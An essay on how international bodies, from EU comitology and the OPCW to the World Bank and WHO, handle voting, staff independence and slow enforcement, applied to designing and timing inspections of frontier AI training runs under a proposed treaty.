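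But governments can influence a draft without voting against it. Until the committee gives its opinion, any member can suggest changes, and the chair must look for a version with the widest possible support. A Commission official who expects to lose will probably amend the draft or drop it. If this happens often, a low rejection rate is a sign that governments have a lot of control. The totals cannot show which explanation is right, because they leave out changes made before the vote.

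The appeal committee's record is easier to interpret, because the committee deals with the drafts on which discussion has failed. Governments created this second vote partly to resolve difficult cases, but from 2022 to 2024 the committee reached no qualified majority for or against any draft. In 2023 it considered 22 drafts, 21 of them on health and food safety, and the Commission adopted all 22.

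### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops account for many of these deadlocks. Companies need EU authorization to sell food and animal feed made from these crops. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists ten authorization decisions the Commission adopted in 2024, on maize, cotton and oilseed rape. For each one, governments failed to reach a qualified majority in the first committee and again on appeal. The Commission then authorized the product, usually about five weeks after the second vote.

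The European Parliament objected to seven of the ten, but only after the Commission had adopted them. Under the 2011 regulation, the Parliament can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft but can keep it unchanged.

These votes are poor evidence that governments correct errors. Governments could have rejected the drafts if most of them had thought the safety assessments were wrong, or approved them if most had thought the assessments were right. Both camps may have held firm views without either being large enough to decide the vote, but repeated deadlock still left every decision to the Commission.

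### The renewal of glyphosate

The case of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, shows more clearly how individual governments behaved. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reports that in November 2022 the appeal committee neither approved nor rejected a one-year extension of glyphosate's license, and the Commission granted it anyway. The Commission then proposed a ten-year renewal. Governments failed to reach a qualified majority on October 13, 2023, and again on November 16, when the appeal committee voted on the same text, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*.

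Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists how countries voted on appeal. Denmark, Spain, Poland and Sweden were among those in favor, and Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against. Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained. Those five have more than half of the EU's population, so neither side could reach 65 percent without some of them.

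Under the regulation, the Commission "may" adopt a draft after such a vote, but it does not have to. But the old glyphosate license was due to expire on December 15, and the Commission said it had to decide before then, according to a statement reprinted by EU Reporter (2023). It renewed the license, citing assessments by the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies, and set conditions including a ban on using glyphosate to dry crops before harvest.

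Germany's agriculture minister responded, "I very much regret this", which GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, used as the headline of its report. Germany had abstained, but its vote alone would not have changed the result. Even if all five abstaining governments had voted against the renewal, only eight countries would have opposed it, well short of the 15 needed. But by abstaining, Germany avoided responsibility for either outcome. Its farmers could keep using the product, and its minister could still criticize the Commission for allowing it.

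A government may also abstain for reasons other than avoiding blame, for example because its coalition parties cannot agree on any other instruction to its delegate. Governments also kept some control at home, because each country authorizes the individual products that contain glyphosate and can restrict their use, according to a copy of the Commission's announcement published by the University of Reading. A government that disliked the EU decision could therefore soften its effects without having voted against it. Such national control would be much less useful in AI regulation, because a model released in one country can cause harm in another.

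The case also shows the danger of applying an objection rule to permissions. The renewal went ahead even though three governments opposed it and several of the largest would not support it. Under an approval rule, the license would have expired. Whether expiry would have been better depends on the science, which the vote did little to settle.

### A reform that governments resisted

In February 2017 the Commission tried to make governments take more responsibility by proposing new voting rules for the appeal committee and the publication of each government's vote. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, the Commission wanted wider "political accountability and ownership" of sensitive decisions, such as those on GM crops and glyphosate.

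The Parliament adopted its negotiating position in December 2020, but governments never agreed on theirs. European Sources Online describes considerable opposition in the Council, where governments would have had to approve the change. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (European Law Blog, 2025).

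The Commission refused a request for documents showing how individual governments had voted in one committee, arguing that disclosure would harm its decision-making. In June 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not shown any serious risk of harm, and the Commission appealed.

Governments may have had other objections to the 2017 proposal, such as a fear of being outvoted more easily under new rules. But they had eight years to change a system that regularly left them without a decision and did not, which suggests that many of them found it convenient. The designers of an AI council could reduce the temptation to avoid a decision by publishing every vote and requiring governments that abstain to explain why, though governments could still give noncommittal reasons.

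### Budget deficits

Governments have more reason to protect one another when the vote concerns a member's own conduct. Russia, for example, used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and governments that lose a trade dispute can now appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. Under the EU's rules against excessive budget deficits, ministers likewise had to decide whether to act against one another's governments.

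In November 2003 the Council suspended the deficit procedures against France and Germany, two of the EU's largest members. A court ruled on the dispute in 2004, but governments did not change the voting rule for fines until 2011, when they adopted the objection rule. A country could then no longer escape a recommended fine just because too few other governments voted for it.

The first serious test came in 2016, when Spain and Portugal faced fines and the EU cancelled them. The Commission was still cautious despite the change in voting rules. A rule that lets a penalty stand unless governments object protects the penalty only if the oversight body's staff are willing to propose it and stand by it.

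Suppose the staff recommend a fine in 10 of every 100 cases that qualify for one, and governments let 3 of those 10 stand under an approval rule. An objection rule might raise that to 9, tripling the number of fines, but 91 of the 100 offenders would still escape one. If the staff instead recommended 50 fines, and governments kept the approval rule and let the same share stand, 15 offenders would be fined. In this example, recommending more fines would lead to more fines than changing the voting rule, though the staff might become more cautious if governments kept overruling them.

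Caution can also be good judgment, since a fine makes a country's deficit larger. The two episodes are not a controlled comparison, because they involved different countries in different economic conditions. But they do show that counting the penalties that reach a vote is not enough to judge a voting rule. An AI body would face the same problem if its staff softened a report on an American or Chinese laboratory because they expected trouble from its government. The council might then accept every staff proposal even though all of them were too weak.

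### Decisions in 30 organizations

The EU is unusual, so evidence from other organizations is useful. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, studied how institutional design affected the number of decisions that a random sample of 30 organizations, half global and half regional, made between 1980 and 2011. They counted the decisions of each organization's main body of member governments, including binding acts as well as resolutions and declarations.

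Raw totals would have been misleading, because the EU makes several hundred decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission only about a dozen. The researchers therefore compared each organization with its own past. Their short-term index compares a year's output with that of the previous three years, and a score of 1 means output has not changed. Their long-term index compares a year's output with the average of all earlier years.

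They then tested whether output grew when governments pooled or delegated more authority. Their regressions controlled for variables such as the number of members, the size of the staff and how similarly the members voted at the United Nations. They also accounted for fixed differences between organizations and for events that affected all of them in the same year.

Pooling raised output in the long run. An organization at the 75th percentile for pooling would score 0.14 higher on the long-term index than if it were at the 25th. When the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the EU in 2009, the model predicted a rise of 0.05. The actual rise between 2010 and 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 decisions. But in organizations that had relied on consensus, moving toward majority voting tended to reduce output at first.

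Delegation alone was associated with fewer decisions on average. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for delegation lowered the predicted short-term score from 1.14 to 1.02. For the International Whaling Commission in 1991, a change of that size would have meant four resolutions instead of six.

Sommerer and colleagues separated different kinds of delegation and found that governments made fewer decisions in the short term when they let independent bodies set the agenda, and in the long term when they let them settle disputes. Letting these bodies make final decisions had no significant effect. This is evidence against the explanation that the organization does just as much, with strong staff making decisions that governments would otherwise have made. The researchers suspect that governments spend time supervising these bodies that they could have spent making decisions.

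The same research also found exceptions. Organizations that started with no delegation tended to make more decisions in the long run once they began to delegate. Delegation also had better results where businesses, scientists and campaign groups had extensive access to the organization. An AI body that starts with no staff would probably benefit from hiring some, whatever the average effect of delegation in older organizations.

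The pooling result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the controls for shared events or for fixed differences between organizations. They had good reasons to include both, but with only 30 organizations, a result that depends on these choices deserves some caution.

### What a count of decisions leaves out

Output does not measure whether the decisions were right, were obeyed or solved a problem. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge this and treat decisions as a necessary first step toward results. Their count gives a vague declaration the same weight as a binding order, although they control for the share of binding decisions. A council that passed three mild resolutions to avoid a hard choice would look more productive than one that made the choice.

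For an inspection body, more decisions can even be a bad sign. The nuclear agency's Board finds a member in non-compliance only when something has gone badly wrong. A year without such a finding may mean that every member kept its promises, that inspectors missed a breach, or that the Board ignored one, and a measure of output would not distinguish between these cases.

The study therefore supports a limited argument for majority voting, that governments find it easier to act when none of them has a veto. It cannot show whether they use that ability to correct their staff or to protect their friends. It also does not cover the EU's committee deadlocks, in which governments make no decision and the Commission goes ahead without one.

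### Evidence for an AI council

An AI body's council would probably vote much less often than the EU's committees, and each vote would matter more. National officials can let hundreds of routine drafts pass, on food labels for example, because a mistake in one rarely does much harm. A vote on whether to halt a training run would affect a project worth billions of dollars and possibly everyone's safety, so governments that never reject routine drafts might still fight hard over it.

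Rare votes also make a short record hard to interpret. Suppose the council considers ten cases in its first decade and accepts the staff's proposal every time. That record would be compatible with a council inclined to overrule its staff in 26 percent of cases, which would have about a 5 percent chance of producing it (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The council might also overrule the staff only in cases involving the most powerful members.

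Researchers could learn more from a complete file on each case than from the votes. The file would need to include the staff's first draft, every change a government requested, any proposals the staff abandoned and the reasons for the final vote. Independent experts could then review the technical evidence without knowing which country or company it concerned. If they usually agreed with the council when it overruled the staff, and the council was as strict with allies as with rivals, that would support the first position. If the reversals mostly protected members' own laboratories despite sound evidence, that would favor the third position. If governments hardly changed anything at any stage, the treaty's default rule would mostly determine the outcomes.

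Governments could collect some of this evidence before the body had any real power. Staff could give delegates invented cases, some with deliberate errors in the evidence, and vary only the nationality of the laboratory. A council that caught the errors would show that it could correct its staff. A council that demanded stronger proof against its own members' companies would probably do the same in a real case. Equal treatment in the test would be weaker evidence of fairness, because delegates have little reason to protect a company that doesn't exist.

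## Can governments control the staff without shaping the findings?

Even a fair council can reach the wrong decision if its staff have slanted the evidence. Governments keep the staff accountable through their control over appointments, budgets and dismissals, but a powerful member state can also use that control to influence what the staff report.

Control can fail in two ways. The staff may act independently of the members, by taking on work nobody gave them or following their own opinions. They may also serve some members' interests against those of the rest. Principal-agent theory mostly addresses the first problem, and the usual remedy is tighter control. But if one or two governments do most of the controlling, tighter control makes favoritism worse.

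### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997, and its members renewed his term by acclamation in 2000. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, then accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. Bustani refused to resign. He has since said that Washington really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war.

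*Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international organizations, records the votes that followed. On March 21 the OPCW's council voted on an American motion calling for Bustani to resign. The motion needed 28 votes and failed with 17 in favor, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed him on April 22 by 48 votes to 7. The 43 abstentions did not count, as in the later vote on Syria.

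Bustani sued. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision that the tribunal could not review, but in July 2003 the judges set the dismissal aside. They held that if governments could remove a director-general at will, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change." They accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a hearing before an independent body, which Bustani never had. The judges did not rule on his claim that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions.

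The OPCW had to pay him the salary he would have earned until May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back. Because the ruling came 15 months after the dismissal and made the organization pay rather than the government that had demanded his removal, it would do little to deter a powerful member from trying again.

### Spying through the Iraq inspections

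After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. Governments lent it most of its staff and paid their salaries. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years. UNSCOM watched more than 300 sites by camera, and in 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians who built the relay stations were American intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside to intercept army communications.

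UNSCOM's leaders had known about a different eavesdropping operation, revealed by newspapers that January, which helped inspectors find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that UNSCOM did not know about the hidden antennas, however, and that their intercepts had nothing to do with its mandate. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, doubted the report, telling Gellman that Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have found any antennas.

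Nobody alleged that the Americans had changed a finding, but Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and could now cite American officials in support. Iraq had already shut the inspectors out after American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned. The officials who approved the operation had considered that it might discredit international inspections, but they went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and they thought discovery unlikely.

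### China's place in a World Bank ranking

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank hired lawyers to investigate irregularities in the report, and they collected about five million documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents their findings.

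In October 2017 the finished draft ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase and wanted China's support for it. Aides to the Bank's president had staff test the effect of adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected that idea for political reasons but asked for another solution. A few managers then looked for scores they could plausibly defend changing. They changed three, which returned China to 78th.

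The inquiry found no proof that the president had ordered improper changes, but it concluded that Georgieva had put pressure on the team. She disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*. The lawyers said they were not accusing Chinese officials of anything improper. According to them, the Bank's own managers changed the ranking to protect the negotiations.

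The publication that had favored China had the opposite problem in its 2020 edition, when the director then in charge acted outside member governments' control. He distrusted Azerbaijan's government and had the team leave out reforms on three topics, over the team's objections. No member government had asked for the change, and he still thought it was right when the lawyers interviewed him.

Employees told the lawyers they had feared retaliation. Some were on short-term contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States. The team raised its concerns with management only after the director had left. According to the World Bank (2021), the first internal reports came in June 2020. The Bank ended the series on September 16, 2021.

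### The WHO's travel warnings

An agency that exceeds its mandate can do some good. In 2003 the rules of the World Health Organization (WHO) covered only a few diseases, such as cholera and plague, and it could make recommendations only after a government had reported an outbreak. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *WHO decides on the exception?* describes how the WHO's staff went further when SARS, a new and dangerous form of pneumonia, spread from China. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO learned of it from other sources and issued a global alert in March. It publicly criticized China for suppressing information. From April it also warned against travel to affected areas of China, Hong Kong and Canada, although no one had given it that power. The governments concerned protested but also worked to meet the WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings.

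Scholars disagree about whether the members later approved of the WHO's warnings. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, treats the warnings as the model for the revised health regulations, which let the WHO declare an international emergency. Benvenisti (2020) argues that governments had the chance to endorse the WHO's approach in 2005 but didn't, because they refused to commit to cooperating. Both accounts fit a compromise in which members let the WHO raise an alarm but did not let it compel anyone to respond.

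The WHO first declared such an emergency in 2009, over swine flu, with advice from a secret committee. Its alerts pressured governments to buy large amounts of vaccine. When the outbreak turned out to be mild, critics accused the WHO of serving drug companies. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen would keep the emergency powers but add transparency and institutional checks.

Some mandate extensions are attempts to please a powerful member. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, analyzed 630,500 job postings from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024. Organizations expanded beyond their original mandates into climate change and AI only when their most important member had made the issue a priority. Organizations dominated by the United States reduced their climate work after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. The job postings show what organizations hire people to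 do, but not what those people conclude.

### Why staff favor the strongest member

In *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (2026), Malis, Rosendorff and Smith use a model of a development bank to show why staff might favor the bank's strongest member without being ordered to or sharing its aims. Each project has a development value, which the ordinary members care about, and a political value to the strongest member, perhaps because it helps an ally. Everyone knows the political value, but the development value is uncertain, and the staff's expertise is how precisely they can estimate it.

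The staff in the model care only about getting projects approved. Preparing a proposal lowers their payoff by *c*, approval raises it by *ψ*, and rejection lowers it by *ρ* because it damages their reputation. They therefore recommend a project only if its chance of approval is at least (*c* + *ρ*)/(*ψ* + *ρ*). If *c* is 2, *ψ* is 10 and *ρ* is 6, that chance must be at least 8/16, or 50 percent.

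The strongest member's votes affect a project's chance of approval. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes at the World Bank's main lending arm, where a routine loan needs a simple majority. A project needs about 40 percent of the other members' votes if the United States supports it (34 of the remaining 84 percentage points), and about 60 percent if it doesn't (50 of the 84).

| Other members' votes in favor | Total if the US supports the project | Total if the US opposes it |
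|---|---|---|
| 35% | 45%: fails | 29%: fails |
| 45% | 54%: passes | 38%: fails |
| 55% | 62%: passes | 46%: fails |
| 65% | 71%: passes | 55%: passes |

The staff will therefore recommend a mediocre project that the United States likes and hold back a somewhat better one that it opposes. As a result, the projects the United States supports have lower development value on average, even though it has no preference for bad projects.

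Expertise reduces this tilt. Members rely more on their own information when the staff's estimates are vague, and they often split, so support for many projects falls between 40 and 60 percent, where American votes decide the result. When the estimates are precise and members have no private interest in a project, nearly all of them vote the same way, so the staff have little to gain from favoring the United States.

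The strongest member may then lose interest in belonging. Greater staff expertise helps it at first, because confident staff recommend more projects, including ones it wants, but beyond some point it loses more influence than it gains. If the staff had perfect knowledge and the strongest member disliked at least half of all projects, it would refuse to join, because it would have to help pay for projects that on average brought it no political gain. Malis and colleagues conclude that staff need enough expertise to be useful to ordinary members, but not so much that the strongest member leaves.

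That conclusion depends partly on the main version's assumption that the strongest member cares only about politics. A government that feared an AI disaster would benefit from expert inspectors even if it had no influence over them. The model also assumes that staff report their estimates honestly, so it does not explain altered data such as China's ranking. In an inspectorate, the same bias would affect which cases reach the council. Staff might bring weak cases against the strongest member's rivals and drop better ones against its allies.

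### Protecting the director and the budget

A director-general limited to one term does not have to please any government to be reappointed. But members lose a good director when the term ends, and the director may still hope for a job from a government afterward. The MIRI draft instead allows a second term if both the United States and China agree, which gives each of them influence over the director throughout the first term.

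Requiring two-thirds of all members to vote for a dismissal would have kept Bustani in office, but it would also protect a corrupt director who had enough friendly governments. A treaty could reduce this problem by allowing a simple majority to dismiss a director whom an independent panel had found guilty of serious misconduct.

Under assessed funding, a formula fixes what each member owes, so donors cannot attach conditions to their money. But members can still refuse to pay, as Bustani said the United States had threatened to do. A reserve would give the body time to find other funding. If the largest member owed 22 percent of the annual budget, a reserve equal to 44 percent of that budget would cover two years of its missed payments.

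UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), received a small share of the revenue from Iraq's oil exports, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, so it did not depend on contributions. An AI body could charge fees for large training runs, but it would then lose income whenever it stopped one. Any secure funding also makes it harder for governments to punish waste.

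### Protecting the findings and the data

Published methods make changed results easier to notice. Bank employees believed that nobody should change a method and apply it in the same year's report, but they could not point to a written rule. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, outside audits and giving researchers the underlying data. These measures might not have protected China's three scores, since the managers chose them because they were open to argument. A public log of every change would have helped more, because it would have shown that all three changes came after senior officials had seen the ranking.

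Publishing methods is a particular problem in AI, because a developer that knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them. The body could give its tests to an auditor before an inspection and publish them afterward.

Inspectors could also have the right to attach a dissenting report. The Bank's team had told the president's aides that China's original data were accurate, but readers of the published ranking had no way to know this. However, an accused government would quote any dissent in its own defense, and some inspectors might dissent to please their home governments. If dissents were signed, governments would also know which inspectors to pressure.

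After the spying reports, the UN combined several protections. Its April 2000 plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000) put most staff on UN contracts, barred them from taking instructions from governments and called for recruits from as many countries as possible. Governments could lend experts only in special circumstances. According to the Arms Control Association, this was partly an attempt to keep intelligence agents out of the inspection teams.

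A mixed team makes it harder for one government to control an inspection, but it also exposes the site's secrets to people from more countries. Changing the staff also risks losing their knowledge. The UN was worried about this by the time of the plan, when about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left.

UNMOVIC also had a rule that governments could give it intelligence but could expect none in return, according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry. Intelligence agencies may share less if they get nothing back. The MIRI draft instead requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. This treats the two powers equally, but it makes every inspector a source of intelligence for both, and other countries with AI laboratories would have good reason to object.

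### Experts from a few companies and two countries

An AI inspectorate would find it harder to recruit independent staff, because many of the people who understand frontier training are employed by the companies it would inspect. They may own shares in those companies or want to return to them. Rules about nationality would not remove these loyalties.

Barring people from inspecting a former employer is the obvious rule, but it could leave mostly competitors' former staff to do the work. Suppose 100 people are qualified to examine a frontier training run, 30 from each of three laboratories and 10 from elsewhere. Each laboratory would have 70 possible inspectors, 60 of them from its two competitors. Those 60 might judge the laboratory too harshly or take its methods back to their old colleagues. Requiring at least one of the 10 outsiders on every team would limit the body to 10 teams at once.

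A waiting period before inspectors could join a company they had inspected would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. But knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly, so few specialists would accept an unpaid wait. If inspectors served five years and the body paid them for two more, its salary costs would rise by 40 percent. Permanent careers would avoid that expense, but the staff would gradually fall behind current methods. The body could also train its own inspectors, as the UN planned to do for UNMOVIC, though training them would take time.

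Balanced teams of Americans and Chinese would help in disputes between their countries, since each side could watch the other. They would protect other countries much less, because both governments might want to hold back a laboratory elsewhere or keep the same embarrassing fact out of a report. At least some inspectors, and preferably the team leader, should come from other countries.

Outside experts can also help an agency escape its members' control. Littoz-Monnet (2017) found that UNESCO officials moved into bioethics, where the organization had no expertise, by recruiting specialists whose authority kept the subject from becoming a political dispute. An AI body could use scientists from AI laboratories in the same way to expand its mandate, possibly in a direction that suited their employers.

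A ban on sharing data would be more tempting to break than it was in Iraq, because a frontier model's weights are worth far more to a rival than Iraqi military messages were to the United States. Officials who thought discovery unlikely might again decide that the risk was worth taking. Letting the host examine the inspectors' equipment would not be enough. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly took the relay stations apart without exposing the antennas. Inspectors could instead work on computers that never leave the laboratory and take away only results that both sides have checked. This would protect the company better but also give it more opportunity to interfere.

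### Signs that a protection works

The absence of a scandal is weak evidence of independence, since the operation in Iraq lasted about three years before the public heard of it. Better evidence is that staff contradict the most powerful member state and keep their jobs and budget. In early 2003, UNMOVIC and the nuclear agency did not support American claims about Iraq's weapons. The United States later opposed a third term for the nuclear agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, but dropped its objection in 2005, and he stayed. The two inspectorates had different rules, so it is unclear from this episode which protection mattered.

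Records of late changes would provide a more precise test. Suppose staff revise 20 scores for countries that are negotiating with the organization. If honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower a score, 15 or more of the 20 would be increases only about 2 percent of the time. But honest corrections may raise scores more often, because governments mostly complain about low ones. Researchers should therefore compare these revisions with those for countries that are not negotiating, and check whether the gap narrows after the organization adopts a protection.

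To detect the tilt that Malis and colleagues describe, researchers would need the files on cases that staff dropped. They could then estimate how strong the evidence had to be before staff sent a case to the council. If staff usually sent cases against the strongest member's rivals when they were 60 percent sure of a breach, but waited until they were 80 percent sure with its allies, the protections were not working. If the gap shrank after a change in the rules on terms or funding, that would be evidence that the change had helped, especially if the gap did not shrink at similar bodies that kept their old rules.

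The body could test its ban on sharing data by hiring security specialists to pose as inspectors and try to take a marked file out of a laboratory. If they succeeded, an intelligence agency probably could too.

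## Could such a body act in time at an AI laboratory?

Even honest inspectors are of little use if they arrive after a developer has finished the model. The bodies described so far have taken months or years to deal with serious breaches, but an AI laboratory can complete a sizable training run in days and copy the model in minutes.

A hypothetical case shows how each design would perform. An engineer tells the secretariat that a data center with 10,000 H100 chips has just begun a training run that the host government never declared. The treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, and the engineer expects this run to exceed it. The host government, which has a seat on the body's 15-member governing council, replies that the chips are running climate simulations. Outsiders can tell that the site uses a lot of electricity, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari,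 2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modeling.

### How long the run takes

The H100's rated speed is 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that speed, 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Real clusters are slower because chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. At 40 percent of the rated speed, the run would take about 70 hours.

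The table compares those times with the deadlines in the two arms control treaties, assuming that the run and the procedure start together. The chemical weapons rows also assume that inspectors arrive in the country after the minimum 12 hours' notice. Under the convention's Verification Annex, the host has up to 36 hours from their arrival to bring them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them inside.

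| Hours after the request | What has happened by then | Run complete at full speed | Run complete at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The chemical weapons council can no longer stop the inspection | 43% | 17% |
| 48 | Chemical weapons inspectors must be at the perimeter | 100% | 68% |
| 96 | The test-ban council must have decided | 100% | 100% |
| 120 | Chemical weapons inspectors must be inside | 100% | 100% |

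Even under the chemical weapons rules, then, the host could keep inspectors outside until 50 hours after the slower run had reached the limit. Waiting at the perimeter would not help them much. They could search vehicles for chemicals, but a laboratory could send a model out by cable. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under three minutes.

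Larger runs give a council more time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the same cluster would take 29 days to reach that threshold. A developer with 100,000 chips could reach it in 70 hours, but would use ten times as much power and have much more trouble hiding the site. The hardest cases are therefore runs only slightly above a low limit, and these runs matter more as training methods improve.

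### The same case under four designs

The first row of the next table is based on the proposed International Superintelligence Agency. The second applies the chemical weapons voting rule to a council of 15 and extends the rule to cover a temporary halt. The third gives a worldwide body powers like the European Commission's, and the fourth leaves enforcement to a national regulator that the body audits.

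| Design | Who orders access | Votes and hours | Who declares a breach | Who can halt the run | If the host refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments approve | Council | 8 votes if all 15 take part; up to 24 hours to decide and 24 to open the site | Council | Host government, at the council's request | Council can recommend sanctions |
| Governments may object | Staff | No votes for; 12 of the other 14 members can stop it within 12 hours | Council | Staff order a temporary halt unless the council objects | Council votes on a penalty |
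| Body decides | Staff | No vote; a few hours | The body, subject to appeal | The body orders it | The body fines the company and asks a court to enforce the order |
| Governments regulate | National regulator | No vote; a few hours if it wants to act | National regulator | National regulator | Auditors report the failure; other states restrict trade |

The first design could get inspectors inside by hour 48. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows 24 hours for seeking consensus before a vote, which may apply to inspections too, and the host then has 24 hours to open the site. At 40 percent of rated speed, the run would reach the limit 22 hours later, at hour 70. If the council needs another 24 hours to agree to demand a halt, its demand would come at hour 72, two hours too late, even if the inspection took no time. The council could act sooner if it agreed at once, but the host's allies would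 have little reason to hurry.

The second design saves time because inspectors can travel while the council considers whether to stop them, and the staff's order to halt can take effect immediately. To block an inspection, the host needs 12 of the other 14 members to object, so three abstentions are enough for it to go ahead. The treaty would still need a short deadline for opening the site, because the voting rule would make no practical difference if the treaty copied the chemical convention's 108 hours.

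Under the third design, the order comes quickly and the formal finding much later. The European Commission, for example, waits at least 21 days before imposing a fine, but this matters little as long as its interim order is obeyed. In the EU, courts and national authorities can enforce such an order. A worldwide body would depend on the host, which in this case denies that the run exists.

The fourth design could be the fastest, since a national regulator with police support might enter the building the same afternoon. But it is the slowest when the government is protecting the laboratory. Other governments might learn of the failure only at the next audit, and a penalty could take much longer. For example, the financial task force put Iraq on its grey list about 19 months after Iraq's evaluation report.

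A host willing to break the treaty openly can let the run finish under any of these designs, because the body's staff cannot cut the power themselves. But if the host refuses to let them in, the council's next decision is simpler. Its members no longer have to judge whether a model is dangerous or the evidence is sufficient, only whether the host admitted the staff before the deadline.

### Approval before training

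If a developer needs approval before it starts, a slow decision holds up the developer rather than the council. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power check the notice before letting them begin. Under that system, a commercial data center would turn away a developer that had not given notice, without waiting for a council vote.

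Governments would have to make companies disclose plans for products they have not built, and accept that an international body might delay a national project. They would also need to set a deadline for the body's reply, which the MIRI draft does not do. Most countries with large data centers would have to take part, since a developer that one country turns away can rent chips in another.

Requiring approval does not stop an owner from secretly using its own chips. The MIRI draft therefore bans more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would break the treaty from the day the owner installed it, perhaps months before training began. Inspectors would then have months to find it instead of 70 hours, and they would not need to know what the chips were computing.

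### Continuous monitoring

Governments could also monitor large data centers continuously. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for these companies to total each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal limit. At 40 percent of rated speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A warning at a tenth of that would come seven hours into the run on this cluster, leaving 63 hours to respond.

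Software classifiers can also look for the patterns of power and network use that training produces. They have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise the work. If inspectors monitored 1,000 large clusters and two were hiding a banned run, a 5 percent error rate means they could expect about 50 false alarms alongside the two real ones. The MIRI draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which would be too few to check every alarm.

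Counters built into the chips would give a more direct answer. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for debugging, and an owner with access to the firmware might tamper with them. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure counters, which would take another 4 years to become widespread. The UN board found that experts disagreed even more widely about hardware that could verify compliance between rival states. The most optimistic expected to produce it at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

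Until such hardware exists, continuous monitoring mostly means people and instruments on site. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. This is a much bigger concession for a government than allowing occasional visits, because it means accepting a permanent foreign presence in buildings that its companies, and possibly its army, rely on. In return, the government would face fewer sudden accusations, and inspectors on site could answer most of those the same day.

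### A waiting period for new models

AI models also become more capable while governments deliberate. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimate that the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. Most of the tasks involve software.

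On that trend, task length doubles every 3.6 months. It would grow by about 20 percent in a month, and about 18-fold in the 15 months that the nuclear agency's Board took to report Iran's breach. A council that took that long would vote on evidence about models that their developers had long since replaced.

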